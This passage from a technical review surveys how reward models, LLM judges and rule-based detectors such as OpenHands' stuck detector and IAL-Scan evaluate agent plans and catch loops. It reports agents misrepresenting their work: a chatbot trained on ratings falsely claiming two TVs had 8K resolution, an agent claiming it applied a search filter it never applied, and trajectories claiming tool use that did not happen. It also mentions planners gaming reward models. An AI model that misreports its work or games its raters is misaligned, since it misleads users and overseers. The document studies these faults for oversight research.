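| Six reward models (lowest to highest) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% | 38.7–43.3% | 34.7–42.7% |
| The agent's own results | 57.3% | 62.7% | – | – |

Balepur and colleagues conclude that the assumption that preferences reflect helpfulness "completely fails" for these plans, but the percentages alone are not enough to show that. With 150 questions of each kind, every figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the participants' 52.0% could reflect either guessing or modest skill.

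The measure of helpfulness is also noisy. Suppose one plan leads to a correct first answer 80% of the time and the other 70%, and eight people try each. The better plan gets more correct answers in only 57% of such comparisons and ties in another 21%. Counting ties as half, a judge who always picked the better plan would score about 67%. The recorded times add some information, but even a perfect judge would probably have scored well below 100% in Planorama.

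Stronger evidence comes from comparing people who got the plan they had picked with people who got the one they had passed over, which does not require deciding which plan was better. The program assigned plans at random, so if people could choose well, the first group should have done better. Balepur and colleagues found little or no difference in accuracy or speed. This also makes it unlikely that individuals knew which plan suited them and that the majority vote hid this. The comparison could still miss a slight ability to choose well. If two plans differ by 10 points in accuracy and people pick the better one 60% of the time, those who get their preferred plan will do only 2 points better.

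People may have been better at predicting speed than accuracy, since a reader can see that a short plan will be quick but not whether it will lead to a mistake. In arithmetic, the majority chose the faster plan 61.3% of the time but the more accurate plan only 49.7% of the time. The rates were closer in trivia, at 56.3% and 53.0%.

### Reward models and the agent

The agent ran on GPT-4o and followed each plan step by step with similar tools. Its results were the best predictor of which trivia plans would help people, but not a very good one, at 62.7%. Testing a plan with one problem-solver gives only a little evidence of how well it will work for another.

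Averaged over both kinds of question, each of the six reward models picked the plan that was more helpful to the agent only 37% to 42% of the time. Noise can't explain this, because it pulls accuracy towards 50% and not below it. A supervisor would have done better by choosing the plan with the lower score. However, the models agreed with one another on 73% to 91% of the pairs, probably because they had similar training data, so a single shared fault could account for all six results. The prompt also asked for a plan to help a person and did not mention an agent.

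Speed may explain part of the problem. When Balepur and colleagues ranked the agent's plans by accuracy alone, the GPT-4o judge picked the better one 62.3% of the time in arithmetic and 67.0% in trivia. When they ranked the plans by speed alone, the figures fell to 45.3% and 52.3%. They do not report this breakdown for the reward models. If the same pattern holds, the reward models were worse at predicting how long the agent would take than whether it would succeed, and their scores would be less worrying for a user who cares mostly about success.

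### What made a plan look good

Balepur and colleagues measured simple features of each plan's text, such as the number of steps, the words per step and the overlap with the question's wording. They then tested how well differences in these features between two plans explained which plan people and models preferred. In this analysis, they merged the reward models' choices with those of the GPT-4o judge.

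The features accounted for 37% of the variation in the models' preferences in arithmetic and 58% in trivia. They accounted for only 12% and 14% of the variation in people's preferences, and never more than about 5% of the variation in helpfulness to people or to the agent. The helpfulness figures are low partly because the helpfulness scores are noisy, and no feature can predict noise. Still, the models' preferences were much easier to predict from the surface of the text than people's were.

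People favoured plans with few steps and few words per step. In trivia, the models favoured plans with more steps, although extra steps made the plans less helpful to both people and the agent. That preference would push a reward model's score below 50%, but it can't fully explain the low scores. In arithmetic, the reward models also scored below 50%, even though the number of steps had no clear effect on the models' choices or the agent's results.

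The models also favoured plans that repeated words from the question, and people did too on trivia questions. In arithmetic, both favoured plans that reused the same few words, perhaps because a list such as "find this, find that" looks orderly. None of these features was reliably linked to helpfulness. A reward model could therefore give a high score to an agent's plan that restates the user's request in a long series of tidy steps, even if that plan is no more likely to work.

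### A basketball question

One arithmetic question is about a basketball player who scores 345 points in 15 games. In each game she makes four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-pointers. How many three-pointers does she average per game?

One plan uses totals. Free throws account for 60 points and two-pointers for 150, which leaves 135 points from three-pointers. That makes 45 three-pointers over 15 games, or 3 a game. The other plan first divides the total of 345 points by 15 games to get 23 points a game. Subtracting 4 for free throws and 10 for two-pointers leaves 9 points, or 3 three-pointers.

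Both plans are correct, and most participants preferred the one that works with totals. Only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer at the first attempt, while everyone who followed the other plan did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people chose the totals plan because adding up before dividing is common advice. Those who followed it probably made mistakes because it involves larger numbers and ends with two divisions in a row, by 3 and by 15. It is easy to forget one of them, and the paper's own outline of the calculation leaves out the division by 3.

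Reading a plan more carefully doesn't always reveal such a weakness. For a trivia question about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton, most people preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over one to find his "major films". Five people searched for the preferred phrase, and the search tool sent them to the page for *John Carter*, a famous flop. The fault was in how the search tool responded to the phrase, which no one could have known from the plan.

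Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by people and the agent to follow some of the least helpful plans. Most failed because the person or agent made a mistake carrying out a correct step. In one plan, a step was to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica", and the participant counted six letters instead of seven. A supervisor that only checks whether a plan is logically valid would miss these failures, so it also has to estimate how likely the agent it supervises is to make a mistake on each step.

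### Judging before the outcome

Comparing plans before using them is a kind of forecasting, and even experts' forecasts can be wrong. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned research idea. Other experts had scored the ideas in advance, and a new group scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or a language model had proposed the idea. On a scale of 1 to 10, the effectiveness score fell from 6.0 to 4.1 for the language model's ideas but barely changed for human ideas, going from 4.83 to 4.78.

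The experts' forecasts were therefore too optimistic only about the ideas from a language model. Language models may be especially good at writing proposals that sound as though they will work, which is a problem for anyone choosing among plans that a model wrote. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant, so the study can't show which source had the better ideas.

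Training can make the problem worse. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advises customers who want a product with a particular feature. Another language model plays the customers.

The customers cannot see the full product details, so they have to rely on the chatbot. When customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training on those ratings made them more and more satisfied, but their purchases got worse. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did. When customers learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the chatbot, training improved both their satisfaction and their purchases.

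Nobody had trained the planners in Planorama to exploit the raters' mistakes. Training a planner against a preference-trained reward model would encourage it to exploit such mistakes, which is the gaming Karpathy warned about. Using the reward model only to choose between two finished plans is less risky, but a milder version of the problem returns as the number of candidates grows, because the highest-scoring plan out of fifty is likely to have a lot of whatever the model wrongly rewards.

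### Training planners on results

Some developers now train planners on what happens when an agent or another model uses the plan. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a planner to write reasoning for a second language model, the executor, which produces the final code or answer and does not change during training. They measured how often the executor succeeded with the plan and how often it succeeded without one. The difference is the plan's gain, *u*, and the planner's reward is

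0.5 × (result) + 0.5 × (quality score) × u

where the result is 1 if the executor's work passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The quality score, between 0 and 1, comes from a reward model that had learned from an LLM judge's ratings of the reasoning.

Suppose the executor succeeds in one of three tries without a plan and in all three with one, so that *u* is 0.67. A plan with a quality score of 0.9 then gets 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If a plan with the same quality score leaves the executor at one success in three, the quality score adds nothing. If the executor fails all three tries with the plan, the quality score subtracts 0.15.

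On programming problems, the executor solved 52.3% when Han and colleagues trained the planner on test results alone. Adding the quality score without multiplying it by the gain lowered this to 51.6%, while the full reward raised it to 54.9%. The drop is too small to prove that adding the score this way does harm, since even measuring the gain with five tries instead of three lowered the result by 1.7 points. The full reward's 3.3-point advantage over the version without the gain is more convincing, although this comparison covers only one small model.

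Developers can also keep the pairwise training method but use an agent's results to choose the preferred plan. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes several plans for each instruction, and an agent learns to carry them out. The plans that lead to success more often become the preferred examples for retraining the language model. *Training High-Level Schedulers with Execution-Feedback Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon GUI Automation* (2025) uses a fixed executor to train a planner for agents that operate graphical interfaces. A set of rules scores the executor's actions, so nobody has to rate the planner's instructions directly.

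All three methods train the planner, not a supervisor, but the same records could train a scorer to rank plans. The GPT-4o agent's results only weakly predicted people's results, so a developer who replaces the executor should probably collect new records.

### Ranking plans for a working agent

Planorama is a good reason not to assume that a preference-trained reward model can rank an agent's plans, but it is weaker evidence that no such model can. The plans were short instructions for people answering questions, and the study's agent had to follow them as written, while a software agent can usually change its plan when a step fails. The researchers had also checked the plans by hand, so a typical pair contained two reasonable plans. Choosing between a reasonable plan and a clearly bad one should be easier. Only seven participants failed the attention checks, some of which asked them to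 reject a clearly incorrect plan.

Ranking plans also makes only a modest difference when there are just two reasonable candidates. If one plan gives the agent a 70% chance of success and the other 50%, choosing at random succeeds 60% of the time. A scorer that picks the better plan 40% of the time, as the reward models did, lowers this to 58%, and one that picks it 60% of the time raises it to 62%. The ranking could easily cost a developer more than the added successes are worth.

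Nobody appears to have repeated Planorama with the models of 2026, which may well be better judges. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human annotators about whether an agent's plan was correct 92% of the time when it had a reference answer, but only 81% without one, and a supervisor for a new task normally has none. Both figures also measure agreement with people's assessments of the plans, and people can misjudge whether a plan will work.

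*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tested how well five frontier models could predict how much various ideas would improve the score on eight small machine-learning tasks. The predictions were good enough to help decide which ideas to try first, but not to replace running the experiments. Their accuracy depended heavily on the task, and all five models underestimated the large changes, which a supervisor would most want to find. The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about those of other models.

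## Plan-RewardBench: can general reward models judge an agent's whole run?

A finished run should be easier to judge than a plan, because its trajectory shows what happened when the agent acted. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing reward models and LLM judges use that record. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair respond to the same user with the same tools, and the evaluator picks the better one. The best of the 21 evaluators averaged 70%, while guessing would score 50%.

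### The pairs

The pairs come from four families of task.

| Family | Pairs | What a good trajectory does | Most common fault in the rejected trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex planning | 484 | Completes every part of a request with the right tools | Unnecessary repeat calls (54%) |
| Error recovery | 361 | Finds a way around a tool error or an empty result | Repeating a failed call unchanged (27%) |
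| Tool irrelevance | 275 | Answers directly, or admits that no tool can help | Claiming to have used a tool (44%) |
| Safety refusal | 51 | Refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones | Complying with a harmful request (44%) |

About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary runs by agents built on various models. Another 8% contain a specific fault introduced by a program, such as dropping a budget limit or repeating a failed call. The remaining 22% are good trajectories in which a language model made a small edit to the text but left the tool calls and results unchanged. Wang and colleagues wanted distractors that an evaluator could not reject for their length or formatting.

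Three LLM judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median became its score. A further review dealt with large disagreements and discarded the cases it couldn't settle. Wang and colleagues then paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones, and kept a pair only if another LLM judge, comparing the two directly, also preferred the higher-scoring one.

Two people also compared 291 of the pairs independently and mostly agreed on which trajectory was better. Their Cohen's kappa was between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the family, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the two people agreed with the labels.

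Some rejected trajectories still succeed. In one planning pair, both agents solve an equation correctly, but the rejected one adds the same three numbers twice. The labelling judge still gave the rejected one 4 out of 5. If a supervisor only has to detect whether a run succeeds, either ranking is acceptable, so some of the "errors" on this benchmark would do a user little harm.

### Accuracy by kind of evaluator

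Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of evaluator. A scoring reward model reads each trajectory separately and gives it a number, and the higher number wins. A generative reward model is a language model trained to compare two candidates and explain its choice. An LLM judge makes the same comparison without special training. The researchers gave the last two kinds each pair in both orders, because the order can change the verdict. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026) found the same inconsistency in reward models that assess how language models manage long-term memory.

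The table shows the best and worst model of each kind, along with GPT-5. The planning column averages four task groups, which count separately in the overall average.

| Evaluator | Planning | Error recovery | Tool irrelevance | Safety refusal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scoring model (Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B) | 72.3% | 69.8% | 66.9% | 58.5% | 69.2% |
| Worst scoring model (QRM-Gemma-2-27B) | 52.1% | 49.3% | 56.9% | 54.9% | 52.8% |
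| Best generative model (RRM-32B) | 69.1% | 67.2% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 66.5% |
| Worst generative model (RM-R1, 32B) | 66.7% | 62.2% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 65.0% |
| Best LLM judge (Qwen-Plus) | 74.1% | 73.8% | 63.7% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 as LLM judge | 64.0% | 69.4% | 69.7% | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| Worst LLM judge (Llama-3.2-8B) | 50.8% | 51.6% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 50.7% |

The ranking at the top means little. Qwen-Plus leads the best of the scoring models by less than a point, and the average gives the 51 safety pairs as much weight as the 361 recovery pairs, even though scores on the safety pairs have a margin of error of about 14 points. GPT-5 had the highest score on safety and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest on tool irrelevance. Both may have benefited from judging pairs similarly to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the closely related models used to produce the labels.

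Scoring models did best where the evidence was explicit. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scoring model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest score on error recovery, 75.4%, perhaps because an error message is easy to spot in the text. On the harder planning tasks with several user requests, no evaluator exceeded 69%. GPT-5 scored 46% on these tasks, which is consistent with guessing because there were only 73 pairs.

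An evaluator that is right 70% of the time can still help choose among attempts. Wang and colleagues had an agent make four attempts at each task in BFCL, a separate benchmark of tool use. Picking an attempt at random scored 49.3, and always picking the best one would have scored 61.5. Using Qwen-Plus to pick raised the score to 55.1, almost half of the possible gain, and using a Skywork scoring model raised it to 52.1. By contrast, the preference-trained models in Planorama did worse than chance.

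### Long trajectories

Accuracy was fairly steady for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. The LLM judges declined fastest, probably because they had to read both trajectories at once. The longest preferred trajectory in the benchmark has about 18,000 tokens and the longest rejected one about 30,000, so few pairs can total more than 32,000. The drop may therefore reflect only a handful of cases.

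The results differ when length is measured in turns instead of tokens. On pairs with more than 30 turns, LLM judges were right 65.8% of the time and scoring models 52.0%. Both did better on pairs with 16 to 20 turns, at 71.8% and 64.8%. Both also did poorly on the shortest pairs, but the cause may be the kind of task, since most tool-irrelevance tasks take only a few turns. Trajectories in Plan-RewardBench average about 11 turns, whereas *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, concerns trajectories of up to hundreds of steps.

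### A blind retry

In one error-recovery pair, a user wants a drawing of a page layout. Both agents create a canvas, try to fill in a rectangle and get an error.

In the preferred run, the agent learns from the error message that the colour needs a fourth value, for opacity. It adds the value, draws again, requests the image and receives it. In the rejected run, the agent fixes a punctuation error in its command and requests the image, but gets only a heading with no image data. It repeats the identical request and gets the same result. It then reports that the canvas exists but the image is incomplete. Another of its tools could have returned the canvas as pixel data, but the agent never tried it.

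Wang and colleagues do not report the evaluators' verdicts on this pair, but they found that evaluators often reward an agent for retrying, even when the retry has no chance of working. Counting repeated calls would not fix this, because the preferred agent also requested the image twice, though it redrew the canvas in between. To tell the runs apart, an evaluator has to notice that nothing changed between the requests in the other run.

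The evaluators' other mistakes also involved crediting visible activity. When a user changed the request partway through, weak judges often preferred the agent that successfully carried out the original plan. When no tool was relevant, judges often preferred an agent that called a tool anyway over one that simply answered. *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests judges by damaging a correct trajectory in known ways, also lists a preference for longer trajectories among the biases to check for.

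### Why experience with chat answers may not carry over

A reward model trained on single chat answers has mostly seen short texts. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had four language models choose between two answers based on material of varying length. Most did well when the material was under 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 all fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on one test at 128,000 tokens, probably because it had stopped giving usable verdicts. Tang and colleagues found that long inputs often made models ignore the required format or write an explanation that contradicted their choice. The evaluators in Plan-RewardBench did better at moderate lengths, so the 4,000-token limit doesn't apply to all models.

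Tool outputs are another difficulty. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that models acting as agents do worse when the answer is in a dense tool log, even if the total length is the same. They also struggle to track a state that changes over many steps. A model that judges an agent has to read the same logs and follow the same changes.

Training on trajectories helps only if they are varied enough. *CUARewardBench* (2025) tested a reward model trained on 860 runs of 43 tasks in the Chrome browser. On a wider range of desktop software, the model correctly identified only 20% of the successful runs. Its overall accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 59.6% for the general model it was built from.

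The quality of a run also depends on the state of the environment, which the trajectory may not show. In one *CUARewardBench* task, an agent compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot showed the file size, so the judge had no evidence of success. *AJ-Bench* (2026) therefore tests judges that can interact with the environment, as Sun and colleagues' verifier does.

### Ranking runs and approving them

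Plan-RewardBench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two finished runs. Even a perfect ranker will pick one when both are hopeless. A supervisor has only one run to judge and has to decide whether it is good enough to continue.

A cutoff would not help, because the scores of a model trained on pairs have no fixed zero point, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading them as absolute measures of value. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix the zero point by letting raters reject every answer on offer. Their model learns the score

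R(x, y) = log [P(rater chooses y) / P(rater rejects all)]

so a positive score means that a rater is likelier to accept the answer than to reject everything. If raters choose an answer twice as often as they reject all, it scores 0.69.

In a small experiment on film-review sentiment, Rho and Lee found that ordinary best-of-N accepted more than twice as many inadequate answers with 32 candidates as with one. Their method, which can decline to answer, reduced such mistakes by 70%. The method could give a preference-trained reward model a meaningful cutoff, but that cutoff would represent what raters accept, not the chance that a run succeeds.

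An unfinished run also gives the judge less evidence. *CUARewardBench* compared two prompts for judging individual steps, one showing the trajectory only up to that step and the other showing all of it. The best model caught 45% of the harmful steps with the partial trajectory and 68% with the full one. It also approved more of the good steps with the partial trajectory, so its overall accuracy was about the same. The prompts differed in other ways too, but a step that looks reasonable when the agent takes it can easily turn out to be a mistake. Researchers have separately tested whether a judge can predict the result of the whole run from its early steps.

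### Benchmarks that judge one run at a time

Other benchmarks test absolute verdicts, though still on finished runs. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares the verdicts of 12 LLM judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one approved had failed. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, approved 83% of the successful runs.

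The judges often accepted the agent's account too readily. In one task, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have applied it, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge concluded that the agent had bought it.

The best single model in *CUARewardBench* did better, with a precision of 82.9% and an accuracy of 80.1% on 272 runs. However, about half of those runs had succeeded. If only 30% had, the same error rates would have given a precision of 67%. The model caught 84% of the failed runs and raised false alarms on 23% of the successful ones, even though it could see how each run ended.

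*CUARewardBench* also tried accepting a verdict only when three combinations of model and prompt agreed. About 92% of the verdicts were then correct, but roughly a third of the runs got no verdict. A supervisor could let those runs continue or ask a person.

The benchmark results broadly show that general models judge trajectories better than chance but make too many mistakes for a user to trust a single verdict. Most of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The quality of the judge matters in practice. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on 931 runs by phone agents and found that those that scored higher also produced better agents when developers used them for training.

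Using a fixed test of the final result instead of a judge also produces errors. Lù and colleagues found that the web benchmarks' official rules passed only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful. One rule rejected a correct answer because the agent gave a national park's name in a full sentence. A reward model trained on outcomes scored by such rules would learn to penalise good runs.

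Lù and colleagues also asked the judges whether each agent had repeated a series of actions without making progress. A judge based on GPT-4o mini, given only the agent's reasoning and actions, flagged 59% of the runs with such loops, and 78% of its flags were correct. When it was also given a screenshot of the final page, it flagged only 19% of the runs with loops, though 92% of its flags were correct. The screenshot seems to have distracted the judge from the sequence of actions, which it needed to detect a loop.

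## OpenHands: detecting loops with fixed rules

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, detects loops with an ordinary program called the stuck detector. The program takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same result for the same record.

*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a log of each run, to which OpenHands adds every action, observation and error as a separate event that it never edits. While the agent works, the loop detector checks the events since the user's last message for five patterns, which the OpenHands documentation lists with their thresholds.

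| Pattern | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same action brings the same observation | 4 times | Running a test again without changing the code |
| The same action brings an error | 3 times | Calling a tool without a required argument |
| The agent sends messages with no user input or progress in between | 3 messages | Announcing a fix and never starting it |
| Two different steps alternate | 6 cycles | Adding a line, removing it, adding it again |
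| Context-window errors recur | No number given | The record is too long for the model, and shortening it doesn't help |

An earlier version of the OpenHands code had a more specific rule for the last pattern, which applied only after the software had shortened the record ten times. It also checked for alternation over only six steps, three of each kind.

When a pattern matches, OpenHands normally ends the run with the status "stuck", which is final, like "finished" and "error". The detector is on by default, but a developer can switch it off, change the first four thresholds, or have the program take corrective action instead of stopping.

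### A short run

In this invented run, an agent has to make a program pass its tests. The last column counts identical steps in a row.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start with the tests. | Run the tests | Failed: config.yaml not found | 1 |
| 2 | The file may be elsewhere. | List the folder | README, src, tests | 1 |
| 3 | Run the tests again. | Run the tests | Failed: config.yaml not found | 1 |
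| 4 | Run the tests again. | Run the tests | Failed: config.yaml not found | 2 |
| 5 | Run the tests again. | Run the tests | Failed: config.yaml not found | 3 |
| 6 | Run the tests again. | Run the tests | Failed: config.yaml not found | 4 |

The detector stops the run after step 6. Step 1 doesn't count towards the four, because another action came in between. The error rule would have stopped the run after step 5, but it doesn't apply because, at least in the earlier code, a command that runs and reports a failure is an ordinary observation, and an error is a separate kind of event.

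The detector ignores event numbers and timestamps when it compares steps, but the tool, the content of the action and the agent's thought must all match. If the thought at step 5 had been "Try the tests once more", the count would have gone back to 1. Test programs also often print how long they took, and a change from 0.42 to 0.43 seconds would presumably make two observations differ.

OpenHands would also miss the water-pump agent from the first section, which opened the same forbidden page three times but never more than twice in a row. Nor do any of its patterns match a cycle of three steps, however often the agent repeats it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, has a feature called *doom loop detection* that would count the three visits to the page as one streak, because using another tool in between does not reset a tool's count. It would not count the reworded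 searches as a streak, because the count resets when the inputs change.

### A false alarm and a miss

The agent from the first section that checks every minute on a long software build can set off a false alarm. Each check returns "Running", and if the agent's thought is also the same each time, the detector stops the run at the fourth check. In OpenHands' own demonstration, the user tells the agent to run the same file-listing command five times, and the detector wrongly flags the agent as stuck after four.

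If the output includes a progress figure, the current rule does not match "Running, 40% complete" with "Running, 45% complete", because they are different observations. The earlier version compared command results only by the command and its exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, so it would have stopped the agent anyway, but it was better at catching the repeated tests with slightly different timings. A developer has to choose which of these mistakes to accept, or give the agent a command that waits until the build ends, so that it has no reason to poll.

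Sometimes an agent that keeps polling is stuck. In *Bug: command_status permanently returns "RUNNING"*, posted on Google's AI developer forum, a user describes a coding agent that kept checking on a command after it had finished. The terminal showed the finished output, but the status never changed, so the user had to cancel the run. Without looking at the terminal, no one could tell from the run's record that this wasn't a slow build. PraisonAI's *Loop Detection*, part of a toolkit for building agents, treats polling that keeps returning the same result as a separate pattern, and warns the agent before blocking it. A mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken stop, though warning first doesn't make the detector more accurate.

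The rules can also miss a real loop. Suppose a program needs the Python package PyYAML, but the agent thinks it is called "yaml". The agent tries `pip install yaml`, then `pip3 install yaml`, then `python -m pip install yaml`, then `pip install --user yaml`. Each attempt fails because no such package exists. The agent is trying the same idea each time, but no two commands match, so the OpenHands rules for repeated steps do not apply.

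*Module loop_detect*, a software component for agent loops, has two rules for such cases. The first removes differences such as flags and quotation marks before comparing commands. The second checks for identical outputs from different commands, and would probably catch the four failed installations. The second rule can cause false alarms, because many commands print nothing when they succeed. For example, an agent that creates a folder, moves a file into it and renames the file gets the same empty output three times while making progress.

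### Falling entropy as an early warning

Rules like these detect a loop after it has started. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues found that a command-line agent's choice of action becomes gradually more predictable tens to hundreds of turns before it begins to repeat itself.

They measure predictability by entropy, which they derive from the probabilities that the language model assigns to the tokens of its actions. For a choice among several actions with probabilities *pᵢ*, the entropy in bits is

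H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An agent that is equally likely to take any of four actions has an entropy of 2 bits. If it gives one action a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

Low entropy alone isn't a warning, since a competent agent is also predictable during routine work. Duan and colleagues therefore use the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the entropies in a window of recent actions with a baseline from behaviour without loops. The test pairs every recent value with every baseline value and counts how often the recent one is lower. If the recent entropies are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the baseline values are 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3, the recent value is lower in 11 of the 12 pairs. If both samples came from the same source, the count would average 6 and would reach 11 or more about 6% of the time. Dividing the count by the number of pairs gives 0.92, which is the same calculation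 as AUROC.

The 6% figure relies on the values being independent, but values from successive steps of one run are not. A supervisor that repeats the test at every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm. The result is therefore more useful as a score, with a threshold chosen using recorded runs, than as a probability.

Duan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to raise the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are. At temperature *T*, each probability *p* becomes proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. If each action were a single token, a temperature of 2 would lower the probability of the favoured action in the example from 97% to 77%. The second remedy was to summarise the history, so that the agent continues from a shorter account of its situation.

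| Model | Runs with loops | With adaptive temperature | With summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Raising the temperature prevented about 40% of the loops in the larger model but only 14% in the smaller one. It reduced loops more than summarisation did in both models, but Duan and colleagues prefer summarisation for strong models because it preserved their accuracy better. A higher temperature makes all of the agent's choices more random, including those it would otherwise have made well, and the unlikely action that breaks a loop may not be useful. A supervisor that gives advice would tell the agent what it is doing wrong, which neither remedy does.

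The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which developers using hosted models may not have. And entropy can stay high while an agent makes no progress. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues found that during training, agents can fall back on fixed templates that look varied but do not respond to the input, while their entropy remains stable. An agent that keeps rephrasing the same failed installation might not trigger the entropy alarm either.

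### Stopping when the text no longer changes

Another way to detect repetition in new words is to compare meanings. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, did this for a pair of agents, a writer that drafts an answer and a critic that suggests changes. The program converts each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and computes the distance between consecutive drafts:

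dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The program stops when the distance is below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. Over four rounds the answer grew from 16 words to 162, but the distance between successive drafts fell from 0.144 to 0.027 and then 0.007. The program stopped after the fourth round, skipping the last two of six. An LLM judge scored the answer's quality at 0.54 in the first round and 0.62 in both the second and the fourth.

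Shrivastava compared several stopping rules on 60 questions that require combining facts from more than one text, applying every rule to the same recorded drafts. Differences between the rules therefore do not come from random variation in the drafting.

| When to stop | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality, compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
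| When the meaning stops changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| After three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| After one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| On any of three signals: approval, unchanged meaning or no gain in quality | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |

The critic never approved a draft early enough to save a round. The rule based on meaning saved 38% of the tokens, but stopping after three rounds saved more, and the first draft scored highest. The rule's saving therefore shows only that six rounds were too many for these short-answer questions, not that measuring changes in meaning is better than setting a lower limit on rounds. The version with three signals stopped sooner but cost more than twice as much as running all six rounds, because an LLM judge had to score every draft.

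Picking the highest-scoring round for each question after seeing all the scores would have raised quality by 0.115. Shrivastava concludes that finding the best round is the important unsolved problem. Some of that gain probably isn't real, because the judge was a small model with noisy scores, and the highest of six noisy scores tends to be inflated by noise.

The larger difficulty for a supervisor is that unchanged text can mean the writer has finished or is stuck. This distinction didn't matter in the experiment because the program could return any draft as an answer, but a coding agent may have nothing to return when its output stops changing.

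### Code with no effective limit

A developer can also look for endless loops before running the agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that searches an agent's source code for "infinite agentic loops". These are paths on which the result of a model or tool call can lead back to another such call, with no effective limit on how often.

It works in five stages:

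1. The tool translates the code into a common list of loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to the stored history, and limits. It covers eight popular frameworks for building agents, which express the same behaviour in different ways.
2. It connects these elements in a graph, including connections that the framework makes behind the scenes, and finds every path that returns to its starting point.
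3. It keeps the paths that a running agent can reach and that either make costly calls or add to the history.
4. It checks whether a limit covers each whole path. An exit that depends on the model's output is not a limit, because the model may never produce that output.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, removes candidates that appear harmless.

The fourth stage requires more than checking that the code contains a limit somewhere. Suppose an agent may take at most ten steps, and an evaluator restarts it whenever the result is unsatisfactory. The ten-step limit applies to each attempt, but nothing limits the number of attempts.

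Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 publicly available agent projects containing 33 million lines of code. The first four stages found 340 candidates and the fifth reduced them to 74. Two of the researchers examined these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six had limits in places where the tool failed to recognise them.

The most common fault, with 17 cases, was retrying after a failure with no limit on the number of retries. Another 16 cases were loops of tool calls with no limit, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on the number of turns. One of the tool-call loops is in a virtual assistant from NVIDIA. If the model returns neither a tool call nor any text, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. If the model kept returning nothing, the program would repeat this forever and the prompt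 would keep growing.

The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those examined, and the researchers confirmed the faults by reading code, so the figure counts loops that could run forever, whether or not they did. It is also an underestimate. While reviewing the alerts of two simpler methods, Hou and colleagues found seven cases that their tool had missed. They also excluded runs that make no progress for reasons that don't show in the code. For example, the agent that tried to install "yaml" could be running in a program with adequate limits and would still waste every step until it reached them.

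### Why a hard cap is still necessary

A hard cap ends a run after a set number of steps, amount of time or amount of spending. It is the only method here that guarantees the run will end, because the quantity it limits rises whatever the agent does. Shrivastava's program has a maximum number of rounds that no setting can disable, and his proof that the program always stops relies on that maximum alone. OpenHands also has a step limit, separate from its stuck detector.

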